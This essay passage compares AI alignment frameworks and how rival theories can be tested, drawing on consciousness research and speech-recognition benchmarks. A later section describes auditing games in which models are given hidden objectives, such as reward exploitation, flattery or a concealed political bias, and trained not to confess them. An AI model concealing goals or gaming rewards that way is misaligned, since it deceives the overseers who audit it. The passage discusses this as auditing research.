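AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One such system, GPT-6 Astra, improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, a result in one of these frameworks. Two of the three frameworks rely heavily on proofs, so their mathematical work should get much faster.

Some of the frameworks' open questions could therefore be settled sooner. An AI might find the set of starting beliefs Kosoy is looking for, or prove that no set can meet all her requirements. AI could also find mistakes sooner, such as the one Gillen and Harwood found in the resampling result.

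Proving a theorem faster doesn't make it quicker to check whether the theorem applies to a real system. Suppose a project needs twelve months to prove a theorem and another twelve to check whether its assumptions hold for a trained network. If AI makes the proof a hundred times faster, the project still takes more than twelve months, nearly all of it spent checking the assumptions.

For natural latents, researchers would need to find out whether real networks make similar enough predictions, and whether the theorem still holds despite the remaining differences. For infra-Bayesianism, they would need to find out whether useful hypotheses about the world have the special structure that makes them easy to compute with, and what to do about mistakes that an agent can't undo. These questions are partly empirical, so researchers in different frameworks could help answer them. For example, someone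 who doesn't believe in natural latents could still measure how much two networks' predictions differ.

Stating the right theorem also matters more when proofs are easier to produce. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled a list of open problems posed by Paul Erdős and had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved", some because somebody had found an old proof. A similar list for alignment would be harder to compile, because researchers in different frameworks disagree about what a sensible version of the problem is.

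Shard theory has the least to gain for now, because an AI can't prove much about shards until someone defines them. The critic who objected to its vague terms recommended making a mathematical version, even a toy one, partly to help people see where they disagreed. With a definition, an AI could work out what the theory predicts for a given course of training, and researchers could compare that with the network's behaviour.

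Mathematicians disagree about how much people learn from proofs that machines write and check. Physics World quotes one sceptic who calls some of this work "AI slop", and another researcher who hopes that computers will translate the proofs back into arguments people can follow. Developers who only want to apply a safety theorem may not need to understand its proof, but they do need to understand its assumptions. Kosoy once said her two main worries about her own plan were that there wouldn't be enough time and that developers would bungle the implementation even if the theory was ready. AI-produced proofs help mostly with the shortage of time.

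### Could natural latents translate between the frameworks?

Wentworth and Lorell's theory of when one mind can translate another's concepts might help connect the frameworks, if it is right. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* illustrates the theory with two imaginary minds, a customer and a bartender, who each describe whatever they see with the shortest possible computer program. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings the right thing. If the customer had sorted drinks by colour and the bartender had sorted them by alcohol content, a customer who wanted a blue drink might have got a pink one.

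According to the theorem, they will understand each other if each has a summary of that kind of drink that meets two conditions. First, the summary and separate notes on each drink's details must together give nearly the shortest description of all the drinks. Second, the summary and the notes on any one drink must together give nearly the shortest description of that drink. A short program can then turn either summary into the other. The program's length is limited by the errors in the two conditions and the logarithm of the length of the data's shortest description.

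A shard theorist and a learning theorist could study the same hundred trained networks, one summarising them in terms of shards and the other in terms of starting beliefs and regret. If both summaries met the theorem's conditions, each researcher could work out the other's summary, and they might find that they had described the same feature of the networks in different words. They could use the theorem without accepting that all minds converge on natural concepts.

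But they would need to have a lot in common already. The post assumes that the customer and the bartender see the same drinks and already divide the world into the same individual drinks, and it calls the second assumption its most egregious simplification. They also share background knowledge and a programming language. Researchers in different frameworks mostly study different things, and they haven't agreed whether the unit of study should be a network, a decision or a whole course of training. Even with the same data and units, there might be nothing to translate, because most datasets have no natural latent.

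Kosoy raised another difficulty in her review of the post. She argued that real categories depend partly on what people care about, since this affects which features are useful to them. A skier and a road engineer may sort the same snow differently because one wants to ski on it and the other wants to clear it. Likewise, the shard theorist might group the hundred networks by what they pursue and the learning theorist by how quickly they learn, and both groupings could be right.

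## How have other fields put rival theories to a common test?

Researchers in other fields have compared rival approaches despite differences like these. Neuroscientists who study consciousness asked supporters of two theories to make conflicting predictions about the same experiment. Speech recognition engineers agreed on a score for comparing approaches, without testing the theories behind them.

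### Experiments that favoured their authors' theories

Neuroscientists still take more than 20 theories of consciousness seriously, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (Yaron, Melloni and colleagues, 2022) classified the published experiments on four of the leading theories to find out how researchers had been testing them. It covered 412 experiments in 365 papers, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Developing The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) Community Hub*.

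Yaron and colleagues found that they could predict from a study's methods alone which theory it would support. In most of the studies, the researchers had also interpreted their findings afterwards instead of testing a critical prediction.

An experiment's method could favour one theory of consciousness over another. Many experiments ask people to report what they saw, and the front of the brain helps them decide and respond. These experiments will tend to show activity there whether or not consciousness depends on it, which suits a theory that places consciousness partly at the front.

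Liad Mudrik, who led the project, pointed out in Medical Xpress (2022) that the combined findings implicate almost the entire brain, which none of the theories predicts. Adding up results from such different methods is a little like adding two doctors' counts of recoveries when each defines recovery differently.

### Agreeing on the test first

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and write down their predictions before anyone collects data. The New York Times (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and colleagues began planning one in 2018. They called themselves the Cogitate Consortium and chose two theories to test.

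The brain does much of its work unconsciously, in many specialised circuits at once. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene helped to develop, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. Dehaene calls this amplification ignition.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified. It identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and measures the amount of consciousness with a number called phi. Nobody can calculate phi for a human brain, but Tononi and his colleagues expect it to be highest in a region at the back, where neurons form dense, grid-like connections.

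*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes how proponents of both theories endorsed the predictions and agreed in advance which results would support, challenge or refute each theory. Neutral teams then collected and analysed all the data.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the first experiment. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond only to a few targets, so the researchers could study what happened when people saw a picture they had no reason to act on.

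The consortium used three methods because each has different weaknesses. It scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates brain activity well but follows it slowly. It scanned another 102 with magnetoencephalography, which is fast but less precise about location. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. These electrodes are fast and precise but cover only the places where doctors put them.

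| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about a picture? | Predicted at the front as well as the back. The front had information about the kind of picture, but little or none about its orientation. | Predicted mainly at the back, with the front adding nothing. Confirmed. |
| What happens while the picture is visible? | Predicted a burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears. Only the first occurred. | Predicted activity at the back for as long as it is visible. Confirmed, but at few electrodes. |
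| Which areas are active in step? | Predicted brief synchrony between the front and areas that recognise faces or objects. The agreed measure did not show it, but another measure did. | Predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back. Not found. |

According to workspace theory, when someone sees a face for 1.5 seconds, the front of the brain should respond about a third of a second after the face appears, go quiet, and respond again after it disappears. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed both responses at the predicted times. The same analysis did find this pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern where it existed.

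Integrated information theory predicts that the back of the brain should stay active for the full 1.5 seconds that a picture is shown. Of 657 electrodes in that region, 25 tracked how long the picture lasted, which was enough to pass the agreed test. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the participants presumably went on seeing it.

Workspace theory's failure is harder to explain away than integrated information theory's. There were 472 electrodes at the front of the brain, and many of them responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. The search for lasting synchrony at the back relied on only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary written after the first results came out in 2023, similarly judged that integrated information theory had not won but that its rival had done worse.

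### How the two camps responded

Ferrante and colleagues, who include Dehaene and Tononi, declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

Tononi's camp said the results supported its main claim, that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. It blamed the missing synchrony on the shortage of electrodes and suggested it might have predicted the wrong frequency. It also objected that the neutral teams had selected electrodes for the synchrony analysis less strictly than planned.

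Supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review from October 2026. They haven't given up ignition, which Dehaene (2026) still presented as a key prediction in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France.

The 2023 protocol predicted a second burst only "if this offset is consciously detected", so a supporter could argue that participants who were looking out for something else did not notice the picture disappear. Ferrante and colleagues find this hard to believe, since the participants' experience clearly changed when the screen went blank.

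In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that journalists were presenting it as a leading, well-tested theory when the experiment had tested only claims about the brain that did not follow from the theory's central ideas. They also objected to the theory's implications, such as that a grid of inactive logic gates could be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers, who took part in the experiment, agreed that the theory had many problems but thought the label was wildly disproportionate.

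The letter's criticism of the experiment had some merit, but it also applies to workspace theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly test the mathematical or computational core of either theory, only its supporters' proposals about where and how the brain implements it. Supporters of either theory can revise those proposals and keep the core.

### What the collaboration achieved

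The collaboration did more for shared observations than for the other four conditions for pooling results. Both camps worked from the same recordings, and the consortium has since released data for anyone to use, including the recordings that *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes.

It did less to establish shared likelihoods. The camps had agreed which results would count as failures, but not how much a failure should change anyone's mind. Suppose Ann and Bob both accept that the second burst was missing and that this counts against workspace theory. Both think the result had a probability of 0.9 if the theory is wrong. Ann gives it a probability of 0.3 if the theory is right, because people might not have noticed the picture disappear, while Bob gives it 0.02. Ann's odds on the theory then fall by a factor of 3, and Bob's by a factor of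 45.

A separate collaboration is trying to fix this. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, published in January 2026, describes a plan to register each theory's predictions and then use Bayesian statistics to compare the theories. This should make it clearer how strongly each result counts, provided the camps accept the probabilities used in the calculation.

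The two camps accepted the same criteria for passing the test, but they shared only some values for judging theories. Tononi's camp also wants a theory to explain why experience feels as it does, for example why space feels extended. Recording when and where the brain is active does not show which theory explains that better.

The collaboration did little to create shared options because it covered only two theories. Feedback was also slow, as the first experiment took seven years from planning to publication. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that such projects cost too much and take too long for a field with more than two dozen theories. Even 24 theories would make 276 pairs to compare. The paper adds that researchers normally revise a theory in response to new evidence, so the projects may not eliminate any theories.

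*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in February 2026, describes a follow-up test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can place electrodes much more freely in animals, so the test might settle whether the synchrony was really absent.

Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the Cogitate study, say in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026) that the field has reached an impasse. They blame the assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious experience. If they are right, the second prediction had a problem that neither camp had reason to look for, because both assumed that someone who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds is conscious of it the whole time.

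According to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale are more dismissive, arguing that the collaboration left both theories largely intact because such theories are too vague and flexible to fail decisively. Highfield also cites an earlier article by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argued that the exercise was worthwhile because it clarified the theories.

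Owen and Goodale would rather start from practical questions. Twenty years ago, Owen's team asked a patient in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, and her brain responded as a healthy person's would. Doctors learned that some patients who seem unaware are conscious, and nobody had to decide between theories of consciousness first.

### A public dataset and a fixed score

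Speech recognition researchers did something similar in the 1980s, after their field had lost the trust of its funders. The linguist Mark Liberman attributes much of that loss of trust to John Pierce, an influential engineer at Bell Labs, who wrote in 1969 that most people in the field behaved like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers. They built impressive demonstrations, but nobody could tell whether one system was better than another or whether the field was learning anything.

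The American defence research agency ARPA nevertheless started a project on speech understanding in 1971, while IBM ran a separate effort (Jelinek 2009, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*). Frederick Jelinek led the IBM group, which treated recognition as a statistical problem. Many of ARPA's researchers instead tried to give computers explicit knowledge of language. The agency was disappointed with the results, and according to Liberman, American funding then largely stopped for about a decade.

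Charles Wayne, a manager at the agency, revived it in the mid-1980s by requiring every group to work on the same task. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho draws on Liberman's account to describe the three parts of this arrangement. Everyone gets the same public dataset of examples with the correct answers. Competitors use it to build programs that predict the answers to new examples. A referee then scores the programs on a test set that no competitor has seen.

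Speech recognition programs are usually scored by their word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. Jelinek quotes a sentence from an early task about naval ships, "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" If a program transcribes this as "How many chips were in Galveston on May 3rd?", it gets one word wrong and adds one. The speaker said eight words, so the error rate is 25 per cent.

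Groups could now compare results without agreeing on how language works. One might write rules based on the work of phoneticians while another counted which words tend to follow which, but the referee needed only their transcripts. A losing group could copy the winner's method without accepting the theory behind it.

Liberman recalls that many researchers disliked the arrangement at first. One complained that it was like being back in first grade, where somebody tells you exactly what to do and then tests you over and over. But funders could see progress, and researchers could try an idea and score it within the hour. Taking part became so useful that some groups joined without funding. Error rates typically fell by a roughly constant percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. At 10 per cent a year, an error rate of 20 per cent would fall to 7 per cent in a decade.

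In 2012 most teams in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, did not use deep neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one and got an error rate of 15.3 per cent, while the next best team got 26.2. Within a few years nearly all the leading teams had switched. This is the kind of exploration that matters in network models, because a few researchers tried an unpopular option and their result changed what other teams chose.

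### What the score left out

Huckvale (1996), in *Learning from the experience of building automatic speech recognition systems*, explains that engineers put performance above everything linguists value in a theory, such as elegance or psychological reality. Linguists want to know how language encodes meaning, and a program could outperform its rivals without helping to answer that question.

The score was a crude measure even of performance. A program that transcribes "Do not fire on the ship" but leaves out "not" has an error rate of one word in six, the same as if it had left out "the".

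A common score can also discourage exploration. In their 1996 paper *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued that a really new approach usually does worse at first than one refined for years. Researchers who must show a lower error rate every time will therefore keep making small changes to the standard system. In Zollman's models, too, communities go wrong by abandoning a good option after poor early results. A shared score makes results easier to compare, but it also lets everyone give up on a promising approach at the same time.

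Competitors' programs can also fit the test too closely. Suppose 100 teams enter a test of 1,000 questions with programs that would each get 80 per cent right in the long run, and the programs' mistakes are independent. The best program will probably score about 83 per cent by luck alone. One team can gain in the same way by submitting 100 versions of its program. In 2015 the organisers of ImageNet banned a team at the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had used several accounts to get around the limit on submissions.

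This problem has been smaller than many people feared, at least for ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect a new set of test photographs. Existing programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the researchers thought most of the drop was probably because its photographs were slightly harder. The programs' ranking hardly changed, so years of competition on the original photographs had still picked out the better programs.

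### Testing theories or comparing performance

The common task method meets more of the five conditions than the Cogitate study did. Competitors can copy one another's methods, and they see the same scores and get feedback quickly. They also accept one standard of success, at least for the contest. They don't need shared likelihoods, because nobody has to work out how strongly a score supports a theory.

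For the same reason, a contest reveals little about which theory is true. A program may win because its designers understand speech better, or only because they have faster computers. Researchers learned less from the Cogitate study than they had hoped, but they did learn about the theories. Supporters of workspace theory now have to explain why the front of the brain did not respond when the picture disappeared, a question that no contest between programs would have raised.

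Consciousness researchers couldn't simply switch to a common task, because the method needs an answer key. People can listen to a recording and write down the words, but nobody has a list of conscious brain states that doesn't rely on people's reports. Owen's work suggests how researchers might get part of an answer key. Some of his later patients answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one activity or another, so researchers could be confident that those patients were aware. The patients who did not answer are harder to classify, because they may have been unconscious or may have heard the question but been unable to respond.

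## What would make the diversity of alignment frameworks count as exploration?

Trying several options counts as exploration only if the results can change what other people choose. Shard theorists, Wentworth and Kosoy are trying different things, but whether this helps the field depends largely on whether alignment has one measure of success or several. In Michelini and Osorio's simulation, researchers with different standards could outperform like-minded ones when each judged success by her own standard, but never when a single standard was correct.

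### One outcome or several?

If a very capable AI system turns on people, it will harm shard theorists and learning theorists alike, whatever either group thinks makes a good theory. This suggests that alignment has one outcome that matters to everyone. If so, it is useful for researchers to try different approaches, because nobody knows which will work. Having different standards for success is mostly a nuisance, because some researchers will be satisfied with results that don't help.

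People disagree about what an AI system should be aligned with. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the preferences people reveal by their choices, the ones they state, and the ones they would have if they were fully informed. An app that serves only revealed preferences may be addictive. AI systems will also have different uses. A hospital might want a guarantee against rare disasters, while a games company might care more about how its characters usually behave. Several standards could therefore be legitimate, as Liebig's and Baeyer's were in research on photosynthesis.

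These disagreements are real, but they don't match the divisions between the three frameworks. Two people could want the same thing from an AI and still disagree about whether a regret bound is progress. Kosoy values theorems because she doubts that anyone can trust a system's good behaviour without a theory to explain it. A shard theorist values experiments because she expects them to show how training produces values. Each standard is largely a prediction about which kind of work will lead to aligned AI, so it could be wrong in a way that Liebig's wish for bigger harvests couldn't.

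So the one-outcome case seems to fit alignment better. That doesn't mean the field should impose one standard now, since nobody knows which is right. Open communication is a good idea in either case. Even when Michelini and Osorio scored everyone by a single correct standard, diverse communities did better if all their members were connected and shared the approaches they had rejected.

### An attempt to produce more approaches

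Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher then at the company Conjecture, argued in 2022 that no existing approach looked like a full solution and that many more people should attack the problem from different angles. He thought the history of science supported this, because important discoveries often combined evidence from several ways of looking at a problem. He started a three-month programme called Refine. Its five participants were to spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers reason, then ten weeks developing their own ideas.

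Five established researchers, including Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to read some of the results and say whether they found them exciting. This is a reasonable way to spot promising people. But if Wentworth found a participant's work exciting and Kosoy found it boring, the participant would have learned more about the two judges than about whether her idea was right.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* announced that no further groups were planned, because making the programme fully serve its aim would have taken more effort and another training programme, SERI MATS, was already doing well at bringing people into this kind of research. Neither reason counts against diversity. But a programme like Refine can only add approaches, and the field also needs ways for a result in one approach to matter to people working on another.

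### What researchers could change

Supporters of each framework could write down in advance how they expect the same trained systems to behave. They would then have shared observations and public likelihoods.

Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, tried this with the maze-solving mouse in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He promised to publish the results whatever they were, and asked readers for probabilities beforehand. One question was whether the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places in at least 75 per cent of mazes by editing some of the network's activity. One reader gave this a 25 per cent chance of being possible and another gave it 93 per cent, so a clear success would have favoured the second reader by about 3.7 to 1. The team did later redirect the mouse by changing a single number, but it's hard to say which reader that favours,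 because nobody had defined "easily".

Other questions had worse problems. Turner asked whether the network had a single objective, several goals that depended on context, or something weirder. The second reader answered that the probability of several goals depended on the definition. When asked whether the team would conclude that the network combined two strategies, the same reader replied, "conclude what you want". Both complaints were fair, because a forecast can test a theory only if its terms are clear and someone other than the theory's supporters can check the outcome. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* later used the same network to look for a more mechanical definition of a shard, which would help make the terms clearer.

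The more mathematical frameworks need results that connect their theorems to something measurable. For example, Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem applies only to minds that make identical predictions. If it could be extended, perhaps under extra assumptions, to two networks whose predictions differ by a measured amount, researchers could use it to predict how well one network's concepts should translate into the other's.

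*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post, argues that minds learn similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. Most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits this rival hypothesis equally well. Researchers could test it by changing a network's design or searching hard for cases where the similarity fails. If the hypothesis is right, the similarity may then disappear. Ordinary image classifiers label a picture of an apple as people do until someone makes tiny changes to it, after which they may label it a toaster. In one study, classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions made more humanlike mistakes. An attacker could get them to label a cloud as a mountain only by adding a dark outline and turning the white of the cloud into snow.

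Supporters of the two hypotheses could predict which concepts would survive such changes, but they would first have to agree on which pressures count as universal. One reader who works with natural abstractions wanted to include only the pressures to predict well and to use resources efficiently. If two networks share a concept only when they have more than these pressures in common, that would count against the stronger hypothesis.

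Researchers could test infra-Bayesianism by training small networks in simulations too complicated for the networks to represent, then comparing how quickly their regret shrinks against a proven bound for such networks. Nobody has proved such a bound yet. Because of the risks, Kosoy has advised against building practical infra-Bayesian systems that could compete with neural networks until the theory is much further along, so these experiments would probably have to stay small.

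Publishing abandoned attempts would give researchers more options. When Turner got stuck on how a rational agent could emerge from a collection of shards, a learning theorist might have recognised the obstacle from her own work. Even a page on what somebody tried and where it failed could be useful. Language models can do much of the searching, so researchers no longer need luck to find a rough note.

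Finally, researchers could state what would make them leave a framework. Otherwise, everyone might accept a result and carry on as before. One reader of the natural abstractions literature complained that people readily agreed that many systems don't share abstractions but didn't count this against the hypothesis. A useful commitment might be, "If forecasts based on shard theory do no better than other people's by the end of 2028, I'll work on something else." Researchers should probably choose different dates and thresholds, because if they all left after the same bad result, they would repeat the mistake of the four researchers in Zollman's example.

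### Twenty forecasts

Suppose researchers train 20 small networks in unrelated simulated worlds. For each network, they name one possible outcome, such as the network going to food instead of water in a place it has never seen. One framework gives each outcome a probability of 0.8, and another gives each 0.5. All 20 outcomes occur. Each was 1.6 times as probable under the first framework as under the second (0.8/0.5), so together they favour the first by 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000 to 1. Someone who had thought the second framework a thousand times more likely to be right should now favour the first by about 12 to 1.

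Supporters of the first framework should expect about 4 failures in 20. Each failure multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. With 16 successes and 4 failures, the evidence still favours the first framework by 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 to 1. With 13 successes and 7 failures, it slightly favours the second.

These figures assume the outcomes are independent. If the networks were so alike that all 20 had to succeed or fail together, the experiment would provide only one observation and the odds would be 1.6 to 1.

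The choice of forecaster used for comparison matters too, since anyone can give every outcome a probability of 0.5 without a theory. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes one that is harder to beat, a model trained to forecast another model's behaviour. It did better than two leading models without that training, even on a type of question left out of its own training. If such a forecaster had given each of the 20 outcomes a probability of 0.75, the first framework's advantage over it would be (0.8/0.75)²⁰, or only about 3.6 to 1. The framework might still be more useful if developers could use it to make forecasts from a training plan, before the forecaster had a finished model to learn from.

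### A framework that makes no forecast

Nobody can yet derive a probability for any of these 20 outcomes from infra-Bayesianism. It is fairer to leave the theory out, so that the results don't affect the odds that it is right. If a referee entered 0.5 for each outcome on its behalf, it would lose by 12,000 to 1 because of numbers that none of its supporters had given.

But supporters could then protect a framework indefinitely by never making a forecast. The philosopher Imre Lakatos faced a similar problem in 1968, when he judged Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a mathematical theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. His main complaint was that the programme's members had worked on ever more specific internal problems and moved away from their original goals. He didn't mainly fault it for failing to predict new facts, which a programme of that kind can't do.

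Infra-Bayesianism does fairly well by this standard. One part of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes agents that don't treat themselves as a special part of the universe. Its original form could not represent an agent that wants some computation not to happen. That is a serious defect in a theory meant to help AI systems learn human values, since people want some things, such as suffering, not to happen. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction with new definitions, which brings the theory closer to its original purpose.

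A framework without forecasts can therefore deserve support for a while. But work on it doesn't yet count as exploration for the rest of the field, and developers shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a system is safe.

### Tests that already exist

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective that involved exploiting errors in how it was rewarded, and three of four teams found it. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and trained 56 models for it to examine.

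Each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, appears in four of the models. The team taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them describes the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text outside the chat format, raised this to 58 per cent.

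Tools for examining a model's internals helped less. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but the agent did slightly worse with them on models with the stronger training against confession. The agent sometimes found a useful clue but failed to see what it meant.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) offers a different kind of test, for methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a task. In one task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A method selects the parts that it rates as important, and the test replaces the activity of all the other parts with their activity on a different sentence. Suppose the whole network scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the selected parts alone score it 3 points above, and a network with every part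 replaced scores the two names equally. The selected parts then account for 3/4 of the whole network's 4-point difference. The benchmark repeats this for selections of many sizes and keeps some test questions private.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using this measure for two purposes. Some wanted to find the parts of a network that help it get the answer right, and others wanted to find every part that affects the answer, including those that push it towards a wrong one. The benchmark has a separate score for each purpose. Alignment researchers could also use separate scores when they can't agree on one standard.

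A second track tests methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into features that people can interpret, did no better there than the network's raw neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a contest based on the benchmark then made substantial progress on this track with non-linear methods, and did well on the other track by combining several methods.

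A third kind of test is probably best suited to comparing frameworks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores a tool by how much better an AI predictor forecasts a model's behaviour with the tool than without it. Researchers could score a framework the same way, by giving the predictor the framework's explanation of a model. They wouldn't need to agree on what makes an explanation elegant or deep.

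| Test | Shard theory | Natural abstractions | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing games | Forecasts of how far a planted behaviour spreads | A tool for reading a model's concepts | Only a practical method for inferring goals |
| Locating parts of a network | A method for finding shards, once somebody defines them | A method for finding natural latents | Nothing at present |
| Improving a predictor | An explanation based on the model's training | An explanation based on the model's concepts | Nothing at present |

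One of the planted behaviours resembles a shard quite closely. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and treats everyone else normally. A shard theorist could study the training data and predict whether the model would also flatter Anthropic's lawyers, or researchers at another company. That prediction would test only part of the theory, because the team taught the behaviours mainly with examples and documents, while shard theory is mainly about rewards.

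The benchmark would also only partly test the natural abstractions hypothesis. Its designers choose a variable in advance and ask where it is, but Wentworth's "thermometer" would have to discover the variables itself. A method based on natural latents could also fail because the method is flawed, even if the hypothesis is true.

Kosoy has sketched a formula for working out what an agent values, and hopes to prove that it gives a nearly unambiguous answer for sufficiently capable agents. Such a formula would be close to what auditors need. But she is far from confident that it is correct, and nobody can yet apply it to a large language model.

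### Measuring too early

A field that adopts a score too soon may learn to improve the score instead of what it was meant to measure. Ren and colleagues found that this could easily happen with tests of AI safety. They combined 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely scores on popular safety tests correlated with it. MT-Bench, which measures how well models' answers match people's preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62.1 per cent. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A company could therefore build a more capable model, get a higher "alignment" score, and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

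The predictor test partly avoids this problem because it compares the same predictor with and without a tool. A more capable predictor would do better in both conditions, and only the difference would count. Ren and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on judgement instead. They criticise alignment theory as driven by intuition, and found it hard to guess in advance which safety tests would be independent of general ability. They recommend that researchers report how strongly each new safety test correlates with capability, which seems to take little effort compared with the mistake it would help avoid.

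Planted flaws may not resemble the flaws that arise in ordinary training. In *AuditBench*, the agent's average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, depending only on how the team had trained them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that results from tools for examining models' internals depend strongly on how researchers planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* cautions that success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

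*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that test models should reliably show the planted behaviour, remain as capable as the original model, and have no unnatural outputs or internal activity that would give them away. Until test models meet these requirements, researchers should give auditing-game scores only modest weight. Suppose a framework has a 50 per cent chance of doing well in an auditing game if it is right and a 40 per cent chance if it is wrong. A good result multiplies the odds that it is right by only 1.25, and a bad one by about 0.83.

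Even a good test can come too soon for a young theory. Its supporters may need years to find the right definitions, and early failures could drive them away before they do. Shimi designed Refine with this worry in mind. He thought constant judgement was corrosive, so he planned to evaluate people when selecting them and at the end, but not in between.

Forecasts can be part of that kind of shelter if little depends on them at first. Turner wrote that someone who predicted wrongly should not look worse than someone who hadn't predicted at all. Funders could follow the same rule for a few years, using forecasts to learn which parts of a theory need work and only later to decide whom to fund. But the shelter needs an end date, because researchers who stay in one framework aren't available to work on another. Wentworth and Lorell might promise their first forecasts within a year of finding a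 practical way to identify natural latents in a network. Kosoy would probably ask for longer, and other researchers could then plan around her date.
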